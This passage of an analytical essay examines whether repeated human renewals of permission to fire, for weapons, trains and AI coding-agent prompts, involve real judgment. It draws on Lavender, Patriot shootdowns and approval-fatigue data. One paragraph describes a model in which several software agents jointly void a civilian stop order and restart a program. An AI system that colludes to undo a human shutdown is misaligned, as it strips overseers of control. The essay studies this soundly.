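A commander at a distant console has a weaker motive to be careful than a train driver. If permission lapses and the enemy crosses the bridge, the commander's own troops suffer and superiors will ask why. If the commander renews too readily and the vehicle fires on a bus, the victims are strangers, and it may be months before anyone investigates. Renewing may therefore be safer for the commander even when it is more dangerous for everyone else. The soldier with the wired switch beside the sentry is closer to a driver's position, but shares only the danger of an attack, not the danger to people in front of the gun.

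An officer who has seized power may be alert, careful and never late with a renewal. The weapon would pass every test that railways have devised, because those tests check whether a human is in control but not which human. The lawful government would still have no control over it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) argues that a faction could likewise keep full control of the software agents that run military computing centres while the lawful authority lost it.

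Ukraine has recently felt the effect of someone else controlling the switch. In October 2026 its forces found that Starshield, the American military satellite service that carries many of their drones' signals, no longer worked properly on fast-moving objects. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports, citing unnamed officials, that the White House had ordered the service slowed during a dispute over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. A senior US official said the president had made no such request.

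The restriction hampered strikes and slowed the interceptor drones that defend Ukraine. Yevhen Karas commands the regiment that counted the 696 suppressed Russian drones. In the Associated Press' *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026), he says that the restriction lasted only a day but that some missions failed and drones were lost.

The same power can be welcome when it stops an unauthorised user. SpaceX blocked Russian forces' access to the related Starlink service on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that this was already reducing their ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. Nobody withdrew a formal permission to fire in either case. But both cases suggest that whoever carries the renewals can make the permission lapse without holding a key, so a state that relies on a foreign network for heartbeat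 authority gives the network's owner a veto over the state's weapons.

### Who should hold renewal?

If the aim is civilian control, the weapon should need the elected government's permission to fire. A government that can only order a stop depends on officers to pass the order on. If the government must renew its permission every day, a rebellious general with the commander's and operators' keys could keep the weapons firing only until the permission expired at midnight.

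This works only while the government controls the list of keys that the weapons accept. Sahoo and Shenk modelled how five software agents might undo a civilian order to stop a computer program. No single agent could do it from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents could. In one case, an agent classed the program as critical, another flagged the civilian official as missing from the list of recognised commanders, which voided the stop order, and a third restarted the program. Nobody had to forge the official's order. The researchers analysed the model by hand, and it concerns computing, not weapons, but a general who could edit the list of valid keys would likewise not need to steal the minister's key.

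Adding a second holder is the obvious protection against one bad or careless one. Suppose that each holder wrongly renews 5 per cent of the permissions that ought to end, misses 2 per cent of those that ought to continue, and decides independently of the others. The rules for combining them give very different results:

| Who must renew | Wrongly renewed | Wrongly lapsed | Holders a usurper needs |
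|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 4% | 2 |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2 |

Requiring both holders to renew makes wrong renewals 20 times rarer but nearly doubles false lapses. Letting either holder renew is convenient, but it makes a usurper's task easier, since the usurper can corrupt either one. Requiring any two of three holders does better than relying on a single holder on every measure in the table, but it needs three people, each with their own link and each spending the same 45 seconds on every renewal.

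The percentages also depend heavily on the two holders deciding independently. If the second holder copies the first holder half of the time, the pair wrongly renews 2.6 per cent of the permissions that should end, ten times the figure in the table. Two officers who look at the same screen and answer to the same superior may well do worse.

Emergency procedures can cancel the benefit. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out that recovery, override and maintenance arrangements may let a smaller group act than the official rule requires. If one technician can load a new key after a fault, that technician can act in place of both key holders. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, barring an agent from requesting an action if it created the conditions for that action raises the number of agents needed, but does not by itself make the system safe. A single agent in the model could also keep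 extending an emergency role after the emergency had ended.

The second and third holders are therefore most useful for the government's daily permission, where three extra decisions a day add almost no work and a usurper has the most to gain. On the ten-minute renewal, they would triple the commander's workload problem. The daily permission also has a serious drawback, because an invader who captured the capital could disarm the whole army by midnight. That fear is why some nuclear forces have the opposite default and may act when cut off from their government. For conventional weapons, a longer reserve permission limited to defending the country's own territory would reduce the danger, but a general who had seized power at home could use it too.

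## What happens when people must approve the same thing again and again?

People who must approve the same kind of request many times usually say yes almost every time, and some stop examining what they approve. It is hard to tell how many stop, because a careful person would also approve most requests if most of them deserved it. The best evidence comes from soldiers, computer users and legislatures. They were supposed to make a judgment, as a commander who renews permission to fire would be, whereas a train driver presses a button only to show that he or she is still responsive.

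### Twenty seconds per target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a system, also called Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. One senior officer, identified only as B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. B. checked only that the target was a man, and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

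According to the officers, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found that 90 per cent of them correctly identified a member of Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. B. recalled that officers checked more at first and stopped as the system's suggestions kept proving correct.

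If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. An officer who examined the evidence properly should have rejected roughly one target in ten. Checking that the target was male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. Lack of time doesn't fully explain why officers checked so little, since 50 targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. Another officer defended the limited check as deliberate, saying the army didn't want to spend staff time on junior militants.

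The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine each target.

*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that Fortune could not verify the anonymous officers' accounts. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. It attributes how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

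Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts partly compatible, since the important question is whether anyone vetted the targets after the machine's initial screening. The army's directive doesn't settle that, just as Canadian National's rules didn't show that its engineers hadn't tampered with the dead-man's pedal. The officers' testimony is detailed enough to take seriously, but it can't show how common B.'s routine was. A log of how long officers spent on each target and what they opened on their screens would be much better evidence.

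### An approval that nobody meant to give

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, so these two made up 18 per cent of the total. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles.

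The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as a radar-seeking missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft's identification equipment was faulty and didn't answer the battery's signal, so the Patriot crew fired.

According to the Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

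More thought alone might not have saved the Tornado. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. Delay would have helped mainly because new evidence was about to arrive.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human step by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned them to "ready". Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how this step failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile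 at the predicted location and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The officer performed the human act that the safeguard required, but was not approving an attack. A commander could make the same mistake if the button for renewing authority to fire also did something else, such as reconnecting the radio or clearing a fault.

Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces both losses to decisions made long before the war. After the system seemed to work well in 1991, the Army cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills". The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classification, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests, especially when events depart from the script. In his experience, officials think little more than a "warm body" at the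 console satisfies the requirement for human control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) similarly criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for setting no standard for the quality of the human's involvement.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine's advice, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments with military personnel found less automation bias than the Patriot and Lavender accounts might suggest.

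Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer, so the researchers could see who abandoned a correct answer because of bad advice. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an automation-bias error and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

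Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. Only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how a month of similar requests affects judgment.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to harm many civilians. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

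This result and B.'s account could both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying their choices, and nobody is pressing them to approve more targets. B. described superiors who shouted for more targets and officers who had been told to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. An officer who generally distrusts a machine can still approve its suggestions quickly when commanders expect it.

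Long experience with a reliable machine may also change how people respond. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Under heartbeat authority, a commander may therefore be least prepared to withdraw permission from the weapon that has made the fewest mistakes.

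Refusing the machine's advice can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Both kinds of experiment would miss some failures. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single best target. A commander who never sees the other candidates can consider the request carefully and still approve the wrong target. A renewal screen that showed only the camera view selected by the vehicle would create the same problem.

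### Minutes instead of hours, and a floor of five seconds

In 2026, American forces used AI much more heavily to select targets. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and identifies possible targets. Kahn and colleagues report that information reached senior commanders in minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points to targeting errors in the same campaign and says it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations. According to Carey's Lieber Institute article, operators in Ukraine report more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

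These accounts describe the pace of the whole process, but none gives the time a person spent on each decision. If software cuts a day of collecting evidence to ten minutes, a commander could use some of the saved time to think for longer or, as critics fear, use all of it to attack more targets.

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't work with any delay would be exempt. ARI bases the figure on research into how quickly people understand a scene. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of it, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the two studies ARI cites tested drivers of automated cars,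 who had to understand the traffic around them, which is simpler than deciding whether someone is a lawful target.

Lavender's reported routine and the Tornado shootdown would both have satisfied a five-second minimum, since B. took 20 seconds and the Patriot crew had a minute. ARI puts the Tornado crew's window at less than ten seconds, but the British summary is the better source because the Royal Air Force's inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. ARI also argues that an operator cannot understand and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which suggests that a five-second minimum is too short. Patriot might well be exempt anyway because it is a defensive system.

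A minimum review time can't ensure that people think before they approve an attack, and ARI accepts that operators also need training, a well-designed screen and commanders who expect them to question the machine. But a minimum time can prevent the worst case, in which people approve attacks faster than they can read the requests. It would also require officials to justify removing the human, whereas at present those who want a human involved often have to make the case for it.

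A five-second minimum for each renewal would mostly affect commanders with many weapons. Someone renewing authority for 100 vehicles separately would spend at least 8 minutes and 20 seconds of every ten-minute interval doing so, which would make a "renew all" button even more tempting. And a person who has already decided to press can spend the five seconds watching the countdown instead of reconsidering.

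### Warnings and permission prompts

Computer users often face repeated requests for approval. A 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt covered more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity, the figures were a third for Firefox and 70 per cent for Chrome.

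These differences are evidence against the idea that people click through every warning. Identity warnings are often false alarms, triggered when a site's owner lets a certificate expire, so ignoring many of them may be reasonable. Firefox also required more clicks to continue and could remember an exception, so users didn't have to answer the same warning again. The study can't separate these effects, but it shows that how often people proceed depends heavily on what the warning is about and how it works.

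Repetition alone can make people respond less to a warning. In brain scans that Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015, activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. Anthony Vance and colleagues followed this up in 2018 with a three-week field experiment, in which people heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed apps on their phones. The experiment is closer to a commander's position than a single laboratory session is, although the participants' decisions did not put lives at risk.

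AI coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, and many ask permission before they change a file or run a command. Answering these prompts is now part of many programmers' working day. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of such prompts. The company called the danger approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

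That may well happen, but the figure doesn't prove it. Programmers presumably want most of the steps the agent proposes, since they asked it to do the job. They also refused seven requests in every hundred, which suggests that at least some of them were reading.

The approval rate depends on which requests reach a person. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that, in its own use, confining the agent to approved folders and network connections had cut prompts by 84 per cent. Suppose users had been refusing 7 of every 100 prompts, and the change removed 84 harmless ones but none of those 7. Users would then approve 9 of the remaining 16, and the approval rate would drop from 93 per cent to 56 per cent although they were no more careful than before.

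People can also supervise without approving each step. An Anthropic study of February 2026 found that new users let an AI agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They may have been supervising more closely while approving fewer steps, or they may have given the agent harder work. A programmer can usually undo a bad change to a file, but a commander who interrupts after the first shot cannot undo any harm it has done.

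### Laws that expire

Legislatures have used expiring permissions for centuries, with much longer intervals between renewals. A US national emergency gives the president special powers, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and informs Congress. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and presidents continued it every year for more than four decades.

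Presidents do sometimes end national emergencies instead of renewing them. Barack Obama ended the one over Burma in 2016, and in 2021, soon after taking office, Joe Biden ended the one Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Both presidents were concluding or reversing a policy, which they could have done without an annual deadline. It's harder to find a case in which the deadline changed a president's mind.

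Congress was supposed to provide a second check. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but for about four decades Congress largely ignored this duty. It voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 it voted to end the Covid-19 emergency, and Biden signed the measure. Without a two-thirds majority in both houses, Congress needs the agreement of the president whose powers it wants to remove. Requiring renewal more often wouldn't fix this, because the problem is who has the power to renew.

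In Britain, Parliament regularly renews the law that authorises military discipline. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it unlawful to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament began passing short-lived Mutiny Acts to authorise that discipline. It let the Act lapse in 1698, after a war with France ended, and did not revive it until 1702. Since the 1950s, Parliament has passed a new Armed Forces Act about every five years and approved a short continuation order in the years between.

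Parliament is now very unlikely to refuse renewal. If the legislation expired, the forces would lose the legal powers they use to enforce orders, and hardly anyone in Parliament wants that. The threat of refusal becomes less believable as the potential damage from a lapse grows. The commander of a missile-defence battery would face the same pressure to renew its permission to fire if each lapse left a town exposed.

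But the five-yearly Acts have changed a good deal without ending the army's authority. The 2006 Act replaced the separate discipline systems of the army, navy and air force with a single one. The 2021 Act required public bodies such as local councils to consider the needs of service personnel and veterans when providing certain services. Ministers could have proposed these reforms at any time, but the deadline guaranteed them a place on Parliament's timetable. The annual orders have had much less effect, partly because members can amend a bill but can only accept or reject an order.

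A legal renewal can be useful even when nobody refuses it. The American notice gives the president's name, the date and a reason, so later critics can see who extended the emergency and how they justified it. The British procedure gives any member of Parliament a regular opportunity to question a minister about the forces. Heartbeat authority could leave a similar record of who renewed the vehicle's permission at 14:08 and on what terms. Requiring the commander to state a reason would make the record more informative, but a commander who had to do this every ten minutes would soon paste in the same reason each time.

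### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove reflex

The approval rate depends on the requests as well as the person. If a share *r* of requests deserves refusal, and a reviewer refuses a share *c* of those and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the rest, then:

approval rate = 1 − *r* × *c* − (1 − *r*) × *f*

A reviewer who never makes a mistake has a *c* of 1 and an *f* of 0, so the approval rate is 1 − *r*. If one request in a thousand is bad, this reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. Someone who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100 per cent, and the difference is too small to notice without a very large number of requests.

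Two reviewers can even have the same approval rate and differ completely in quality. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 | 7 | 93% | 7 |
| Refuses 7 per cent at random | 5 | 65 | 93% | 65 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 70 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both match the figure for Claude Code, but the random one approves nine times as many bad requests. An army that ordered its commanders to refuse a fixed share of renewals would therefore learn nothing about their judgment, and would disarm some weapons for no reason.

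When bad requests are rare, a perfect record is little evidence that a commander is checking each one. A commander who renews one vehicle's permission every ten minutes makes 72 decisions in a 12-hour shift and 720 in ten shifts. If one request in a thousand should be refused, a commander who judges every request correctly still has about a 49 per cent chance (0.999^720) of refusing none of the 720.

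Better evidence would come from how approvals vary with the requests. A commander who is thinking should usually take longer over a crowded bridge than an empty one, and should refuse more often when the vehicle's cameras are blurred or its target reports start to conflict. Someone who takes four seconds in every case is probably renewing by reflex, like the German drivers pressing the Sifa pedal at a steady rhythm. But experts can recognise a familiar scene quickly, so no one should be faulted for speed alone. Renewals that narrow the permission, perhaps by removing part of the area, also suggest that the commander is thinking, but a count of approvals and refusals would miss them.

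Another approach is to ask the commander, soon after a renewal, what was on the bridge. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, suggests that investigators of a harmful incident ask whether the user was attentive and trusted the machine uncritically. Those questions would also be useful before anyone is harmed. But the answers would depend on memory, and a commander can notice everything on a bridge without considering whether firing there is still justified.

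The most direct test is for independent reviewers to examine a random sample of approved requests and count how many they would have refused. Another is to plant test requests whose right answers are known in advance. For Lavender, reviewers could have reopened the full intelligence on a few hundred approved targets. If about 10 per cent were not militants, the same share as before the officers' review, the officers' approval had removed none of the system's errors. For the vehicle at the bridge, reviewers would need the pictures available to the commander at each renewal, so the console would have to store them with each decision.

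## Can a renewal be made to require judgment?

Designers can make a renewal harder to give by reflex, but no device can confirm that the person giving it has judged the situation. American accident investigators spent 11 years asking for an alerter that required thought, then gave up because nobody had built one. For weapons, the measures that seem most useful are a permission that shrinks unless the commander gives reasons for keeping its full scope, and regular testing with requests the commander ought to refuse. These tests should be run in exercises, because false information in a live weapons system could get someone killed.

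### The alerter nobody built

After the Sugar Valley collision, where the engineer could have silenced the alerter in his sleep, the NTSB recommended research into an alerter that would reset only after "cognitive responses". According to the NTSB (2007), the Federal Railroad Administration reported in 1993 that it had awarded two contracts for proposals to stop engineers resetting existing alerters by reflex. By August 1997 the contractor had proposed a prototype but dropped it because it considered the market too small to justify the work (NTSB 2007).

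The agency believed it had shrunk the market for better alerters by announcing its support for positive train separation, which automatically stops a train before it can run into another. It told the NTSB that this technology and a new project on fatigue had "superseded" the need for the research. The NTSB replied that train separation would not be widespread for the foreseeable future, and the line at Red Oak still had no such system in 2011.

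A collision near Delia, Kansas, had meanwhile revived the question. At about 2:15 a.m. on 2 July 1997, a Union Pacific freight train ran through a siding, passed the stop signal at the end and hit the side of another train, killing its own engineer. According to the NTSB (1999), he had probably fallen asleep during the nine and a half minutes in the siding. He had not answered the other crew's repeated radio calls or dimmed his headlight for their train, as engineers normally do. Just before the collision he did dim it, possibly because the other train's horn had woken him, but he did not brake. He could apparently still perform a familiar courtesy without understanding that he had to stop.

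After the accident, the NTSB asked the regulator to require a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every locomotive that ran on lines without train separation. But the locomotive in the accident had no alerter, so the accident was at least as good an argument for requiring an ordinary one.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) replied in April 2000 that it now required a dead-man's switch or an alerter on passenger trains without train separation. The requirement did not cover freight trains, and an ordinary alerter satisfied it. Union Pacific, which had received the same request, answered that its new alerters were already "cognitive", though not optimally, and that nobody sold anything more sophisticated. The NTSB accepted this answer. On 6 August 2002 it also closed its request to the FRA as "Reconsidered", because the device it had in mind did not exist.

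In 2007 the NTSB acknowledged that engineers could still reset every alerter by reflex or by moving the controls. After the collision at Anding, it asked only for an alerter of some kind on lead locomotives that lacked automatic train control. Union Pacific's reply shows how a weapons rule could fail if it demands a "cognitive" or "meaningful" renewal without defining a test for it, because a supplier could apply the word to an ordinary button.

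### A mental task instead of a button

One month after the NTSB closed its request, *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) reported a trial of roughly the kind of device the NTSB had wanted. Four university students each worked one session by day and one by night, lasting four or eight hours, on tasks that required sustained attention. They used a standard locomotive alerter in one session, and a simple mental task replaced it in the other. The researchers measured the students' reaction times and the percentage of time their eyes were closed, a common sign of drowsiness.

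Eye closure and reaction time both worsened during the night. Students using the alerter with the mental task closed their eyes less at night and reacted faster by day than students using the other alerter. But each student used one kind of alerter by night and the other by day, so each comparison was between different people, probably two in each group, and one unusually sleepy student could have produced the whole difference.

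The trial was the first of three planned phases, and it is unclear what became of the others. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, reports that the US government's Volpe Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested several new alerting devices and found them ineffective on their own, partly because they were not designed for locomotives. For example, a sensor that tracks a car driver's head from the roof is of little use in a locomotive cab, where the ceiling is high and the driver gets up and walks around.

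Even a cognitive task that worked would not show that the engineer had judged whether the train should keep running. Adding 17 and 25 correctly is better evidence that the engineer is awake and attentive than pressing a button, but the attention is on the sum, and at the wrong moment the sum could distract the engineer from a signal.

### Watching the driver

A camera can monitor for drowsiness without requiring the driver to do anything. Aboukhalil proposed combining one with an ordinary alerter, so that the alarm would sound only if the driver had stopped using the controls and seemed to have closed their eyes. In a computer simulation, the combination cut false alarms from 42 an hour to 2, but its alarms came about two seconds later than the ordinary alerter's, and it missed a few per cent more of the real cases.

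The saving might be smaller in practice, since 42 prompts an hour is about five times the rate in the simulator studies by Rohter and Jacobius and by Ozdemir and colleagues. Aboukhalil also modelled the camera on a prototype that worked only in darkness. In measurements on 13 real trips, engineers' heads were turned too far for a console camera to capture their eyes about 6 per cent of the time, and engineers were elsewhere in the cab for another 2 per cent.

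Twenty years later, that difficulty remains. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (July 2026), Dunn, Miller and colleagues tested two newer systems for the Federal Railroad Administration. Nine passenger engineers drove a full-sized simulator along a dark, monotonous route for two hours in each direction while a single infrared camera above the controls monitored their faces. Five of them also wore eye-tracking glasses.

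The study has no detection rate or false-alarm rate, because the researchers had no independent record of when each engineer was drowsy or inattentive. Its counts still suggest that neither system was reliable:

- The camera recorded 232 periods of more than five seconds in which an engineer seemed to be looking away from the track. The five engineers who wore the glasses accounted for 213 of them, so the glasses probably confused the camera. It also tracked the pupils poorly for more than half of every engineer's session.
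- For those same five engineers, the camera recorded 32 eye closures of more than five seconds and the glasses recorded 65, even though some of the glasses' data were missing. They can't both be right.
- The glasses recorded one engineer's eyes as closed for more than three minutes. When the researchers checked the video, they found that the glasses had probably slipped.
- The camera lost one engineer's face for nearly four and a half minutes.

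Losing sight of the engineer's face is a particular problem for a safety device, because the camera alone can't show whether the engineer has stood up or collapsed out of view. Tired engineers also tend to stand and move around to stay awake, so the camera is most likely to lose them when they most need monitoring. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for use in a real cab. Adding cameras would help but would cost more.

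Drivers may also object. For *Eyes on the Tracks*, Rietveld (2024) held focus groups with four Dutch train drivers and four office employees. They worried that the company would use the measurements to judge individual drivers, for example after an incident, and they weren't always convinced that a camera improved on the dead-man's pedal. The company could try to win their trust by not storing the data, but an army that wanted to check its commanders' renewals would need to store its data.

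A camera would work better at a commander's console than in a train cab, because the commander usually sits facing a screen. It could confirm that the commander looked at the current picture of the bridge before renewing the vehicle's permission to fire. That would be good evidence of presence and fair evidence of attention, but not evidence of judgment, since people can look at a picture while thinking about something else.

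### Breaking the rhythm and asking a question

The simplest change is to make the timing irregular. Suppose the vehicle's permission lasts ten minutes, and the console prompts the commander to renew it at a random moment between five and nine minutes after the last renewal. If the console also rejects any renewal made before the prompt, the commander can't settle into a rhythm the way the German drivers did with the Sifa pedal. Aboukhalil mentions anecdotal reports of such habits continuing in sleep, with engineers making button-pressing movements in bed at home.

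Some Australian freight locomotives already vary the interval between prompts, though nobody seems to have measured how well this works. It should prevent people from renewing by reflex on their own timing, but it does little against someone who waits for the prompt and then taps. It also adds work, because the commander would renew about nine times an hour on average, instead of about seven with a prompt every nine minutes. Requests for different vehicles would arrive at random, so they would sometimes form a queue.

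A renewal could also require the commander to state what has changed since the last one. With a free-text box, commanders would soon just type "no change". A question with a checkable answer is harder to answer by habit. One renewal might require the commander to mark every person on the current picture of the bridge, and the next to say which way the last vehicle was heading. TRL's spoken questions to train drivers worked in a similar way. Dattel and colleagues' trial comes closest to showing that a mental task helps, but its evidence is weak.

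Checking a commander's answers requires correct answers to compare them with. If the vehicle's own software supplies these, a commander who marks a person the software has missed would be marked wrong. The console should therefore treat any disagreement as a reason to hold fire and look again, never as the commander's mistake. The questions also take time, and if each one added 15 seconds to a 45-second decision, the workload limit would cut the number of vehicles one commander could supervise from 12 to 9. A commander can also count the people on a bridge correctly without considering whether firing near them is justified.

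### A permission that shrinks

Both of those designs try to prevent reflex renewals. Another approach allows them but shrinks the permission each time. Suppose the vehicle may fire on the bridge and on 300 metres of road at either end. A plain tap renews the permission but cuts the stretch of road covered at each end by 100 metres. To keep the full 300 metres, the commander has to select the area again and give a reason. After three plain taps, the permission covers only the bridge, and a fourth ends it.

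Under this design, a commander who stops thinking about the bridge loses permission to fire in about half an hour, even while answering every prompt on time, so nobody has to check whether the commander is paying attention. With an ordinary renewal, the same commander could keep the vehicle authorized to fire all day.

No one appears to have tested, on weapons or trains, whether a renewal can be made to require judgment. The British Parliament's renewals of military law are a distant parallel. Parliament renews the law either by an Act, which members can amend, or by an order, which they can only accept or reject, and the Acts have brought far more change. This may be because people think harder about terms they can alter than about a yes-or-no question, but Parliament also spends much longer on an Act.

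Soldiers who rely on the vehicle need to know which stretch of road it covers, and they would find it harder to keep track because the area would now change every few minutes. An enemy who worked out the pattern could wait for the area to shrink. Commanders might also paste in the same reason every time, though requiring a fresh mark on the map would make this harder, and reviewers could look for repeated wording.

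### Counting the commander's other work

Modern alerters accept a throttle movement instead of a button press, and a console could accept real command work in the same way. Redrawing the vehicle's area, rejecting a target or zooming in on the bridge would each restart the ten minutes, so a busy commander would see few prompts.

Counting activity as renewal is more dangerous with a weapon than with a train. Suppose the commander zooms in because something that looks like a bus has appeared on the bridge. If zooming counts as renewal, the commander extends the vehicle's permission to fire at the target by checking a doubt about it. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers made a similar mistake. Activity is also weak evidence of alertness, as the collisions at Sugar Valley and Hoxie showed.

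The console could instead require the commander to do some command work before renewing, without counting that work as a renewal. The renewal button would stay locked until the commander had opened a current picture of the bridge and the list of recent engagements. This would add a few seconds and leave a useful record of what was on the screen. Commanders would no doubt learn to open both and press the button without reading either, but they could not renew without the evidence in view.

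### A second person or a fresh one

Adding a colleague is the oldest safeguard, but the evidence on whether it keeps people alert is discouraging. *Performance and alertness of railroad engineers on long duration trips* (Karnali, 2004) describes an experiment in which eight men operated a train simulator through two long nights, once alone and once with another person in the cab. Neither their alertness nor their performance differed significantly between the two nights. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But in 2007 the NTSB concluded from accidents that a second crew member was "no assurance" against inattention caused by fatigue. The conductor was in the cab during the accident at Delia.

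Two people in a train cab look out at the same darkness through the same long shift, and each may assume that the other is watching. A second officer would be more useful if they saw the request separately and recorded a decision before learning the commander's. Doing this for every renewal would double the work, but checking a random tenth would take much less. If ten commanders each supervised 12 vehicles, one extra officer could check a tenth of all their renewals and be busy only 70 per cent of the time. The commanders wouldn't know which renewals the officer would check.

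Rotation replaces a tired or complacent commander with a fresh one. In Dattel and colleagues' trial, drowsiness increased as the night went on, which supports shorter shifts at the console. A successor may also question a permission that the previous commander has renewed 40 times and no longer notices.

But a successor doesn't know what happened before the handover, and handing over 12 vehicles at a minute each would occupy both people for 12 minutes. Rotation can also cause the fatigue it is meant to relieve if it constantly moves people between day and night shifts. Aboukhalil reproduces two weeks of a US freight engineer's schedule in which the starting time changed on almost every working day, leaving no regular time to sleep. Swapping commanders every hour or two within a fixed shift would avoid this problem.

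### Requests that ought to be refused

None of these designs shows whether the commander would refuse a bad request. The direct way to find out is to present some.

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag. The screener then gets a message that the weapon was not real. Supervisors learn how many of these weapons each screener finds, and screeners see enough of them to remember what they are looking for.

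For the vehicle at the bridge, a planted request would look like any other request for renewal, but something would be wrong with it. The picture might show a bus among the armoured vehicles, the permitted area might include a clinic, or the vehicle's last two target reports might contradict each other. Suppose that over several weeks a commander answers 1,000 requests, of which 50 are planted, and refuses 40 of the 50. Then:

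estimated catch rate = 40 / 50 = 80 per cent

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 11 percentage points

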